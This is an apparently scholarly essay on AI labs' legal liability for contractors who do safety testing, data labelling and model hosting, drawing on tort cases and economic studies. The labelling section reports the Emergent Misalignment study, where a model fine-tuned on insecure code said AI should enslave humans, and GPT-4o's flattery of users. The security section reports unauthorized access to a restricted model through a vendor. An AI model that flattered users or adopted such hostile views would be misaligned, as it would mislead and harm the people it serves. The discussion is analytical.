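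Inspections are worthwhile for society as long as they cost less than the precaution's net benefit of $3 million. If a reliable check cost $4 million, it would be better to accept the risk or find another way to do the job. Under a negligence-based duty, however, the lab might still pay for the check, because ensuring care would eliminate its $10 million expected liability. Liability can therefore make a lab spend too much on supervision as well as too little.

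Worse, the ordinary American rule makes supervision legally risky. Brooks describes a 1972 case from Washington state in which there was enough evidence to support a claim that Standard Oil had controlled its contractors' training, largely because it had given them safety manuals. A lab's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the lab should say as little as possible to its contractors about safety. If the lab is liable for its contractors' carelessness whether or not it supervises them, it no longer has that reason to avoid supervising them.

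### When the lab cannot pay either

The small lab in the table also skips the precaution, and a large enough disaster would exceed any lab's ability to pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of disaster. An advanced programme costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% chance, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1% chance.

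The basic programme costs society about $2 billion, the advanced one $1 billion and the comprehensive one $400 million, counting both the programme itself and the expected damage that remains. A strictly liable developer counts damage only up to its own $5 billion, so its totals are $60 million, $75 million and $205 million. It therefore chooses the basic programme, which is the worst of the three for everyone else.

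Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives such a developer a significant incentive to choose either of the better programmes, since a careful developer might owe nothing. On these figures, that holds for the advanced programme if a court would certainly accept it as reasonable care, because the developer would pay $50 million to avoid a total cost of $60 million. But even complete immunity would not be worth the comprehensive programme's $200 million to a company that could risk liability at a total cost of $60 million. A regulator would have to require that programme directly, and Ramakrishnan does call for regulation before harm occurs as well as liability afterwards.

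Making labs liable for their contractors is therefore most useful for harms that would bankrupt the contractor but not the lab, such as the $500 million accident.

### Do companies hand over danger to escape liability?

In one notorious case, Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone in 1973 to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Life Sciences bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the pesticide back to it. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and emissions sometimes stopped nearby traffic. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million. Alberini and Austin report that the company was worth $32 by then, and it never paid the fine.

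Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the American economy. They studied hazards that make workers ill many years later, when a small employer may have closed. A contractor could similarly be gone before a hidden flaw in a model did any damage. Between 1967 and 1980, changes in liability rules made hazardous work more expensive. Their regressions linked these changes to the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries, and they concluded that avoiding liability had caused "roughly a 20 percent increase in the number of small corporations" in the country.

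That is a very large effect, and counting small firms is an indirect way to measure it, because new firms can enter a risky industry without taking over work from a large company. Alberini and Austin instead compared toxic spills across American states and years. States adopted strict liability for cleaning up contaminated sites at different times, with 27 having it by 1987 and 40 by 1995. Those with serious spills were more likely to adopt it, so the policy looked ineffective until the researchers accounted for this in their statistical model. They then found that strict liability reduced the severity of spills. In the 1999 version, they also found signs that risky production was moving to smaller firms, and they thought this was widespread.

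Another, more cautious version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* finds that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but have not necessarily grown in number. This casts doubt on the 20% figure more than on the basic worry, because victims are no better off if a lab gives its most dangerous work to an existing small firm than if it creates a new one to do it.

Companies sometimes outsource safety. Brooks cites research by James Rebitzer on the American petrochemical industry, where the rules on employers' liability encouraged big companies to have contractors train and supervise some workers. Rebitzer found that this was common, even though the big companies were often better placed to do it.

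#### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

Brooks argues that companies will not always behave this way, because a careless contractor also endangers the company that hires it. In his example, a job is worth 100 if there is no accident and 0 if there is one. Low care costs 2 and leaves a 2% chance of an accident, while high care costs 10 and leaves a 1% chance. An accident causes 1,000 in damage, and the contractor has assets of 500.

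If the company does the job itself, it expects to make 76 with low care and 79 with high care, so it is careful. If the contractor does the job, the two firms together expect to make 86 with low care and 84 with high care. They make the most by outsourcing the work and being careless, and part of that profit comes at the victims' expense.

The result changes if a court might make the company pay what the contractor cannot. If the chance of that exceeds 70%, the company does better to keep the job in-house and be careful. The threshold falls to about 57% if the damage is 2,000 instead of 1,000. For AI, this suggests that a vague possibility of liability may do little good. In Brooks's example, a lab whose lawyers put the chance at one in three would still outsource, and it would not even want the contractor to take more care.

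Brooks tested the idea on oil shipping. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, and Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The Act greatly increased the liability of ships' owners and operators and let states impose more. Of the 23 coastal states in Brooks's study, 20 set no limit on companies' liability. The industry predicted that the big oil companies would leave American waters to operators with old ships and few assets.

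The opposite seems to have happened. About 20 large oil companies carried 28.8% of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States in 1989, 62.2% in 1990 and 66.7% in 1996. In Britain, where the law had not changed in this way, the large companies' tanker shipments rose by only 12% between 1989 and 1990, compared with 114% in the United States, and soon fell back.

The federal Act did not make cargo owners liable, so an oil company might have hoped to avoid liability by hiring an independent tanker. Brooks thinks the large companies did not rely on this because some states did make cargo owners liable, courts might decide that a company had controlled its carrier, and a spill would hurt the company's reputation whoever owned the ship. Companies that kept using independent carriers set up expensive systems to inspect the carriers' vessels.

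The size of the jump is a little suspicious, because Congress passed the Act only in August 1990, yet the large companies' tonnage for the whole year was more than double what it was in 1989. Their share of the American tanker fleet hardly changed until 1992 and reached 42% only in 1996. Brooks attributes the delay to the cost of adding and removing ships, but part of the jump may reflect chartered ships or a change in how the records identified operators. *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market*, a doctoral dissertation, also objects that economists' models leave out many important parts of oil spill law.

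Many of the oil companies still tried to limit their losses by moving their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names, and Texaco took its name off a fleet of 31 tankers. A lab could do something similar by putting its riskiest testing into a subsidiary with few assets. Liability for contractors would achieve little unless it also extended to the parent company.

#### Making the contractor able to pay

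Another solution is to require the small firm to have enough money or insurance to cover the harm it could cause. According to the American Economic Association, a 2001 Texas law required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover, and insurers set premiums based on each driller's finances and safety record. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small drillers produced less under the law and that their environmental results improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

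Florida combined the two approaches for oil spills. It made the cargo's owner liable for any cleanup costs that the ship's owner or operator did not pay, unless the ship met the state's financial security requirements. A rule like this gives a hirer good reason to check a contractor's finances.

Courts have been warier than legislatures about asking whether a contractor can pay. In 1977 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in a New Jersey case that a hirer could be liable for choosing a contractor with too little money. By 1993 it had abandoned that view because it did not think New Jersey was ready to expand liability that far.

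### Objections to making the hirer pay

In 1956 Glanville Williams complained that judges were announcing non-delegable duties without explaining them, and the complaint is still a serious one. If calling a duty non-delegable means only that the hirer loses the case, a lab cannot predict which tasks the label covers. The economic argument, that the hirer can influence the work and the contractor cannot pay for its mistakes, explains only some of these duties. Essex County Council would have owed Annie Woodland the same duty if Direct Swimming Services had been rich and fully insured, because she was in the school's care. Any sensible test for labs has to treat the promise to look after someone as a separate reason for liability.

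Morgan thinks that borrowing from contract law has made the confusion worse. The analogy cannot show why a company should owe a stranger the same careful work it promised to a paying customer, because the stranger has no contract with it. Openly recognising vicarious liability for contractors would be more honest, but a general rule would make a lab liable for every lapse by every supplier, including wealthy suppliers whose work it cannot supervise. A narrower rule could be just as open about the reasons for liability and cover only the tasks where those reasons apply.

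A more practical objection is that specialists often know more than the people who hire them. American courts have traditionally justified the ordinary rule by reasoning that the contractor is better placed to reduce the risk and spread its cost. A lab that may be unable to judge the work of an expert in dangerous viruses can still ask for a second opinion, inspect records, require insurance, or decide not to go ahead when it cannot get a reliable answer. The objection is strongest when the specialist is also rich or well insured. Liability then gives the people who understand the risk a direct reason to reduce it, and making the lab liable too does little except create more litigation.

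Making both companies liable may also mean that both insure the same risk. They can avoid some of this duplication by buying a joint policy or agreeing which of them will insure. Some extra cost will remain, since each insurer and each set of lawyers will want to examine the risk. For routine, low-risk work, that cost is a good reason to keep the ordinary rule.

The hardest objection to answer is that a small lab might have to give up testing or leave the market, while a large one can absorb a $500 million judgment or at least find an insurer. An English judge had little sympathy for this sort of argument in an 1880 case about a steam engine on a public road. He thought a machine that could not earn enough to pay for the damage it did was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". The Texas results partly support him, since some of the production the state lost may have done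 more harm than it was worth.

Ramakrishnan replies that useful products can fail this test too. Liability probably drove some vaccines off the American market, and the industry recovered after Congress limited manufacturers' liability. A small lab doing valuable safety research might be in a similar position. Legislatures could subsidise its insurance, or exempt small companies from some duties, as California's SB 53 does. It would be harder to justify letting a small lab run the most dangerous tests through a contractor when neither could pay for an accident, because the accident could do as much harm as one at a large lab.

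### After the lab has paid

A lab that compensates a victim can then try to recover the money from its contractor. In England and Wales, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a court divide the loss between those liable as is just and equitable, as the High Court did between the council and the lifeguard in Annie's case. The court can order anything from no contribution to full repayment. In most American states, a hirer who is liable only vicariously can recover the whole amount from the careless contractor, even if no contract provides for it. A lab that was itself careless would normally bear a share.

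The lab can also ask for an indemnity in the contract. If the contractor can pay, the indemnity gives it a strong reason to be careful, and the victim can still sue the lab. But an indemnity is less reliable for large losses, which are the ones the lab most needs covered. If the contractor has $20 million and the harm is $500 million, the indemnity is worth at most $20 million, and less if victims have already claimed some of that money.

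Many service contracts weaken it further by capping what the supplier owes the customer, often at about a year's fees. The cap does not bind victims, who can still sue the contractor for everything it has, but they may prefer to sue the richer lab. Brooks warns that a small supplier may take less care if it expects this. If victims sue the lab instead and the cap is $1 million, the contractor has only $1 million at stake, and the precaution saves it just $10,000. A lab that accepts a low cap has agreed to make its contractor judgment-proof, at least against the lab's own claims. It would do better to negotiate a much higher cap for dangerous failures and to withhold payment when an inspection shows that the contractor has skipped a precaution.

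Some contractors ask for the opposite, that the lab indemnify them. This can be fair when the lab controls the danger, but an indemnity that covered the contractor's own carelessness would remove most of the contractor's financial reason to be careful.

#### Insurance that excludes AI

Insurance can solve the problem in the example if the premium depends on how careful the contractor is. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, full cover for the $500 million harm would cost $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it. The contractor would spend $2 million on the precaution to save $5 million on its premium, just as a solvent lab would. If the premium were the same either way, the contractor would have no reason to take the precaution.

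The contractor first has to find a policy that covers the harm. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses for general business liability policies that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for some professional and management policies, which applies to almost any use or development of AI. Insurers do not have to use these clauses, and a few specialists sell policies specifically for AI risks.

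A certificate showing that a contractor has $500 million of cover is therefore not enough for a lab. If the policy excludes AI, the contractor has only $20 million to pay for any harm its AI work causes. The lab should also check its own policy, because cover for its own mistakes may not extend to a contractor's. Both companies may find that they can insure against ordinary accidents at work but not against the AI harm they wanted cover for.

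### Five questions for any outsourced task

The following test, which no court or legislature has adopted, combines the legal rules on danger, care and statutory duties with the economic argument. It consists of five questions about any safety task a lab might hand over.

1. Does failure threaten grave harm to people outside the lab and the contractor?
2. Has the lab undertaken to protect people who have no say in how the work is done?
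3. Does the lab alone control the information, access or decision that the task needs?
4. Could the contractor pay for the harm, from its own assets or from insurance that actually covers it?
5. Is the failure in the very function that the lab handed over?

The answers lead to one of three outcomes. Sometimes the lab must do the task itself, because only the lab has the power to make the decision involved. If a model behaves alarmingly during training, for example, a consultant can recommend stopping, but only the lab can stop the training. Hiring an adviser should not count as making the decision.

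More often, others may do the work but the lab should stay liable for it. An undertaking to protect people is enough to justify this even if the contractor is rich, for the same reason it was enough in Annie's case. Without an undertaking, grave danger should not be enough by itself, as Lord Sumption argued. The lab should then be liable only if the contractor also could not pay or the lab alone controls the relevant information and access. With or without an undertaking, the contractor must have failed in the function it was hired to perform.

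This is stricter than present law in some places and looser in others. English and American judges do not usually make liability depend on whether the contractor can pay, and a claimant who argued that they should would be asking them to go further than the Third Circuit was willing to go in 1993. A legislature could more easily make labs liable for certain dangerous tasks unless the contractor had proved that it could pay, as Florida did for oil. Where a statute already puts a duty on the lab and does not let the lab transfer it, the lab must answer to the regulator whatever the five answers are.

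Liability may pass to the contractor when the work threatens no grave harm and the lab has not undertaken to protect anyone. It may also pass when the work is dangerous but the contractor is a specialist who controls the work, has all the necessary information and carries enough insurance. A large construction firm that builds a data centre would usually qualify. The lab would still be liable for its own negligence in choosing the contractor. If the task is dangerous, that negligence should include failing to check what the contractor's insurance excludes.

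## Data labelling

When a lab outsources data labelling, it hands over thousands of choices that together teach the model how to behave. For each choice, a worker reads two of the model's answers and marks the better one. A single mistake usually has no effect, so the work looks safe to outsource. Some of the material can also make the workers who read it ill. The law treats the public and the workers very differently.

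### From instructions to behaviour

The lab first writes instructions, which for safety work set out which requests the model should refuse and how to score an answer that reveals too much. A vendor then recruits workers, often under another brand name or through a subcontractor in the workers' own country. Some workers choose between answers, while others write good answers for the model to imitate or checklists that an automated grader uses to mark the model's work. AI models now produce many of the simpler labels, so labs increasingly pay for people with professional knowledge, such as doctors and programmers.

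Vendors check quality by slipping in questions with known answers, giving the same item to several people, or asking senior workers to review a sample. The lab can run its own checks before using the data.

Labs use workers' choices between answers to train a reward model, which scores each answer. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *b*)</sup>). Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the workers' choices as closely as possible. Labs then train the main model to produce answers that score well.

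Labs seldom publish their contracts with vendors, and most of what outsiders know comes from journalists. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then the best-known vendor. Reuters reported that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year and was preparing to leave. Surge AI, a rival, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024 and has worked for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor, which later suffered a serious data breach, recruits professionals for several labs. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes how Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, provided most of Facebook's content moderation in Africa.

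The best-documented contracts are three that OpenAI signed with Sama in late 2021. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that they were worth about $200,000 in total. Sama's workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise them. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home between $1.32 and $2.

A vendor with Surge's revenue could pay for many accidents, but one that depends on a single customer may not be able to. Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi in April 2026 after its contract with Meta ended, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

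### How a bad label becomes a safety problem

Even experts make a lot of mistakes. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI models that Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had compiled from questions by academics. It estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the answers. The test's makers put the figure at about 18% after their own review. When compiling the test, they had told reviewers that they need not fully verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes. The exam is a test rather than training data, but a lab that buys expert answers under similar time pressure should expect similar errors.

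Some workers also get an AI model to do the job. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky et al., 2025) estimated that about 30% of workers on a summarising task used one when nobody had told them not to. Asking them not to, and making it harder to copy and paste, cut this by about half. A lab that pays for human judgment may therefore be getting another model's judgment, including its blind spots.

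Other faults come from people's tastes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote pairs of answers in which one had more of some superficial feature, such as length, jargon or flattery. Reward models scored that answer higher in more than 60% of cases, and their choices differed from those of human judges in about 40%. The researchers linked the problem to patterns in the preference data.

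Biased mistakes do much more damage than random ones. Suppose careful workers prefer the safer of two answers 80% of the time, but 40% of the workers are not careful. If the careless ones choose at random, the safer answer is still chosen 68% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5), and the reward model scores it higher by 0.75 points, compared with 1.39 if all the workers were careful. If the careless ones always choose the longer answer, and the longer answer is the dangerous one, the safer answer is chosen only 48% of the time. The reward model then scores the dangerous answer slightly higher, and the lab trains its main model on those scores.

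Bad examples can also affect behaviour far outside their own subject. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A set of 500 examples also had a much weaker effect than the full 6,000, which suggests that a few stray errors are less worrying than a large batch with the same fault.

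A lab can cause this kind of problem even if no worker is careless. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and encouraged bad decisions. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI's mistake was in how it used the ratings, since users had only said what they liked.

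People can also corrupt training data deliberately, which is harder to detect than carelessness because they can try to hide it.

### When the work harms the workers

A labeller who becomes ill from reading descriptions of child abuse would normally sue her employer. In British law, employers owe their staff a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work. The leading case is *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English*, which the House of Lords decided in 1937. Mr English was leaving a Scottish pit at the end of his shift when someone started the haulage machinery, and a line of wagons crushed him against the side of the road. The company could not escape liability by leaving the system of work to a qualified manager. The employer's personal duty mattered because workers at that time generally could not sue an employer for a colleague's carelessness.

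The duty also applies when an employer sends a worker to work under someone else's system. In *McDermid v Nash Dredging* (1987), a deckhand worked on a tug that belonged to his employer's Dutch parent company. The captain, who worked for the parent, was supposed to wait for two knocks on the wheelhouse before moving off, but he did not, and the deckhand lost a leg in the ropes. The House of Lords held the employer liable. A vendor whose staff use a lab's software and follow the lab's time limits is in a similar position and could not excuse itself by blaming the lab for an unsafe system.

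Disturbing material can make a system of work unsafe. In *Kozarov v Victoria* (2022), the High Court of Australia held the state of Victoria liable to a solicitor who had developed post-traumatic stress disorder from working on sexual offence cases. Several judges thought her employer should have recognised the risk from the nature of the work alone.

None of these cases gives the labeller a claim against the lab. The duty comes from the employment relationship. Lord Thankerton explained it in 1937 in terms of what a worker agrees to when he contracts to do the work, and the labeller has no agreement with the lab. To sue the lab, she would have to show that it was really her employer, had taken on a duty to protect her, or had itself been careless.

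#### California's Privette rule

California makes it particularly hard for a contractor's employees to sue whoever hired the contractor. In *Privette v. Superior Court* (1993), a roofing company's employee burned himself with hot tar and sued the owner of the building. The Supreme Court of California held that he could not use the rule on peculiar risks, because workers' compensation, the insurance scheme for injuries at work, already covered him. That scheme protects employers from most lawsuits, so allowing his claim would have made the owner pay more than the careless roofing company.

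Most American states take a similar view. FindLaw's *Property Owners’ Duties To An Independent Contractor’s Employees In Delaware* describes the claim of Carl Roca, a pipefitter who developed cancer after other contractors' workers handled asbestos near him. The Delaware courts gave four reasons for rejecting it. Hirers pay workers' compensation premiums through the price of the job. The scheme pays injured workers, which was the original purpose of the peculiar-risk rule. Hirers may lack the expertise to recognise dangers within a contractor's trade. And the workers have other claims, for instance if the hirer was actively negligent.

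These reasons apply less well to labelling. A freelancer on a labelling platform may have no workers' compensation, although the California court extended *Privette* to self-employed contractors in 2010. The expertise argument is even weaker, because a lab chooses the material and may know better than the vendor how disturbing it is. But the peculiar-risk rule covers only physical harm, so a labeller with a purely psychiatric illness might lose in court even without *Privette*.

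She would do better to rely on an exception. In California, a hirer is liable if it kept control over part of the work and used that control in a way that contributed to the injury. If a lab made her review 200 violent passages an hour, she could reasonably argue that this exception applies. A landowner who fails to warn a contractor about a hidden hazard can also be liable, and a court might apply the same rule to a lab that disguised the contents of its data. In 2020 Facebook agreed to a $52 million settlement with American moderators who had worked for its contractors, so the court did not decide whether Facebook had owed them a duty.

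General safety rules should not count against a lab. Roca argued that the site owners took control by requiring hard hats and safety glasses, among other things. The Delaware judge replied that courts should encourage such rules, not penalise the people who adopt them. On that view, a lab could safely require its vendors to provide counselling, although the Standard Oil case from Washington state shows why its lawyers might still worry.

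#### The Kenyan cases

Kenyan courts may be willing to go further. Daniel Motaung moved from South Africa in 2019 to work for Sama in Nairobi, where he reviewed graphic posts for Facebook. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* records that he developed post-traumatic stress disorder and lost his job soon after he tried to form a union. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying colleagues. In May 2022 Motaung sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner. Meta's lawyers answered that the company "was not and has never been his employer". His lawyers argue that Sama was Meta's agent, because Sama's staff worked in Facebook's internal systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time.

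More than 180 other moderators sued in March 2023 after losing their jobs. Some told the Associated Press they had watched horrific content eight hours a day for about $414 a month, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan workers win High Court appeal to take Meta to trial* describes the group as data labellers as well as moderators.

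In June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer" and said it should provide them with medical and psychological care. According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, the judge relied partly on the moderators' use of Facebook's own software. The moderators' supporters had high hopes for the ruling, as the headline of Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) shows. But the judge made these interim orders before any trial. Mediation collapsed that October, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could continue in Kenya, without settling the dispute over the dismissals.

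The trial had still not begun in April 2026, when the employment court ordered a Meta director to face cross-examination. According to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026), the moderators dispute her statement that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing them. The court also refused to dismiss Motaung's amended claim, and the parties were waiting for a hearing date. In November, Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) reported that the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing companies.

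Kenyan politicians could change the law before the courts rule. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took its problem to Kenya's president after the moderators sued. Thirty-five tech workers have challenged in court a bill that they say favours technology companies. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*, the Majority Leader confirmed that companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed.

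If the final judgment repeats what Justice Ongaya said, labs that use Kenyan vendors have reason to worry. Labellers often work in a lab's own software too, and a "true employer" would presumably owe them the employer's personal duty directly. A lab could reduce the risk of being found the true employer by letting the vendor choose the tools and set the pace, but it would then know less about how the vendor treats its workers.

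### When the model harms someone else

Suppose a model tells a man to take ten times the safe dose of a painkiller because a vendor's workers had approved similar answers without reading them. If the lab owed him a non-delegable duty, it could hardly call this collateral negligence, since it had hired the vendor to judge answers. A labeller who posted confidential prompts online would be a harder case, like the tester who lost a laptop. The workers' instructions also matter. If the lab had asked them to rate only grammar, they would have done nothing wrong by approving a well-written but dangerous answer.

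The man's main difficulty would be showing that the lab owed him such a duty. Judging answers is not dangerous in the way blasting is, and most users are not in a lab's care. He would often do better to sue the lab for its own negligence. Annie Woodland's council had no opportunity to correct her teacher's carelessness at the poolside before it hurt her, but a lab can inspect the labels a vendor sends back and test the trained model before anyone relies on it.

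Another Kenyan lawsuit follows this approach. Two Ethiopian researchers and a Kenyan human rights group allege that Facebook amplified posts that fuelled ethnic violence during Ethiopia's civil war, and moderated them too slowly or not at all. Among other things, they want Meta to employ enough moderators who know the relevant languages. Because they are challenging Meta's own choices, they should not have to prove that any particular moderator at Sama was careless. Nothias reports that in April 2025 the High Court allowed the case to proceed.

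Whichever claim the man brings, he has to prove that these labels caused this answer. The experiment with insecure code is evidence that bad examples can make a model dangerous, but it doesn't show what caused this answer. Proving causation is close to impossible with a single label, because the model might have learned the dose from a website, and removing one label from several hundred thousand would probably change nothing.

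A large faulty batch is easier to trace. The lab could compare the model before and after it used the batch, or train a smaller model with and without it. OpenAI identified the likely cause of GPT-4o's flattery within days. But the lab holds the models and the records, and it has little reason to run such an experiment for someone suing it. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) argues that contracts which limit liability make this worse, because they distance AI developers from the harm and obscure where the fault began. Even if a court made the lab prove that its vendor was not negligent, as California required of car owners with faulty brakes, the man would still have to prove that the labels caused his injury.

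### Which parts of the work should stay with the lab

The five questions about outsourced tasks lead to different answers for different parts of the chain.

The lab itself should decide the safety instructions for labellers. A mistake in them could teach the model to help with weapons or mishandle suicidal users, and every vendor would repeat it. Outside doctors or biologists can write drafts, but only the lab can decide what its model should refuse. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had told raters at its contractor GlobalLogic to stop skipping questions outside their expertise, and instead to judge the parts they understood and add a note. Google said that individual ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. If a rating made this way did lead to an injury, blaming GlobalLogic for following the instruction would be unfair.

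Liability for individual labels can usually pass to the vendor. One wrong label is unlikely to cause grave harm, so it matters little that the vendor may be unable to pay for a disaster, and the lab has normally made no promise to anyone about the label. When a few specialists write most of the data on a dangerous subject, however, their mistakes could cause grave harm. If three virologists write all the examples that teach a model which questions about pathogens to refuse, the lab should remain liable unless their firm has suitable insurance and the information it needs to do the job.

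A lab may have another firm check its finished data, but the lab should remain liable for the check when the data concerns safety. Only the lab can see the work of all its vendors together and compare it with how the model behaves after training. A checking firm that sampled 1% of the items and missed a fault in half of them probably could not pay for the consequences. The check also costs little compared with evaluating the finished model, and it can catch biased labels before they affect the model's behaviour.

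The questions are harder to apply to protecting workers, because the first one is about harm to people outside the lab and the contractor. The vendor employs the workers and should be mainly responsible for their safety. But many of them have no say in what they read, and a lab that publicly promises them counselling or limits on graphic material has undertaken to protect them. It should be liable if the vendor carelessly fails to provide what the lab promised. Without a promise, the lab should still be liable for its own negligence in what it controls, such as the choice of material and the time limits. That is close to California's current law.

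### Labs that buy a standard dataset

Labs also download public datasets and buy finished ones that many other customers use. The case against making labs liable for hidden mistakes in this data is fairly strong. They did not write the instructions or choose the workers, and they cannot supervise work that ended years ago. If every user were liable, each would have to repeat the same checks, and small labs and universities would suffer most. Researchers might stop sharing data if users demanded indemnities from them.

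English law once gave employers similar protection when they bought standard equipment. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a metal tool splintered and blinded a worker in one eye. The manufacturer had been careless, but the House of Lords held that the employer was not liable, because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and could not have found the flaw. Parliament reversed that result in 1969, but only for employees, who can now recover damages from their employers. Employers must also carry insurance for injuries at work. People harmed by AI models have no comparable protection.

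A lab that buys standard data should still have to look for faults that a careful buyer would find. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of images, included more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse. Anyone who trained on the same version after that could not call the problem hidden. The protection should also end where the lab starts telling the seller what to produce. If it asks the seller to add 5,000 examples of refusals, written to its own instructions, it has hired a contractor for those examples, even if the rest of the dataset is standard.

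## Security of models and data held by contractors

Data vendors keep their workers' identity documents and bank details, along with labs' instructions. A firm that tests models may have accounts for a model that the public cannot use. If any of this leaks, a criminal usually does the worst damage. Courts are often unwilling to make a careless company pay for what a criminal chose to do, so a victim suing the lab over its contractor's poor security faces an extra obstacle.

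### From Mercor to Mythos

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for labs. In late March 2026 a hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their products to AI models. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported Mercor's confirmation that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about that claim, and reports that labs' datasets and project details had leaked were unconfirmed. Meta paused its work with Mercor and began its own investigation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*.

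On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because it was so good at breaking into computers. In tests the model found thousands of unknown security flaws, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems first.

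Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small private online group had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's evidence was one unnamed source, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. One member of the group reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's access with information from the Mercor breach to find the model. The source said the group had avoided using Mythos for cyberattacks, and claimed the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

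SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had seen no sign that the activity went beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. That leaves open which contractor was involved, whether the contractor's employee shared the access deliberately, and whether either company had neglected an obvious precaution. A court would need those answers before it could hold anyone liable.

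Attackers continued to get in through suppliers. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), LiteLLM's maker reports that it published another compromised version in October 2026. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), published the same month, describes a reported intrusion through third-party software. A lab could hardly argue now that an attack through a supplier was unforeseeable.

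### When a criminal causes the harm

English law does not generally require people to protect strangers from criminals, and foreseeing a crime does not always create a duty to prevent it. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company had left a minibus at a stop with the key in the ignition. Someone stole it and killed a cyclist, and the Court of Appeal held that the company was not liable.

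The result is different when protection from criminals is part of the job. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked. A thief took the owner's jewellery, and the same court held the decorator liable. He could not blame the thief, because he had failed in his duty to keep thieves out.

New York's highest court applied similar reasoning in favor of a stranger in *Kush v City of Buffalo* (1983). Two teenagers with summer jobs at a school took chemicals from a poorly secured laboratory and left them outside, where an eight-year-old found them and hurt himself. The court held that the theft did not excuse the school authorities, because theft was the danger that made secure storage necessary. Section 449 of the second *Restatement of Torts* states the same principle for deliberate wrongs in general.

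A restricted model is more like the chemicals than the minibus. The lab restricts it because someone might use it to attack other people, which is a good answer to the argument that the attacker alone is to blame. The victim must still show that the lab or its contractor owed her a duty, which *Topp* would make difficult in England. She must also prove that someone was careless, and skilled hackers sometimes get past reasonable defences.

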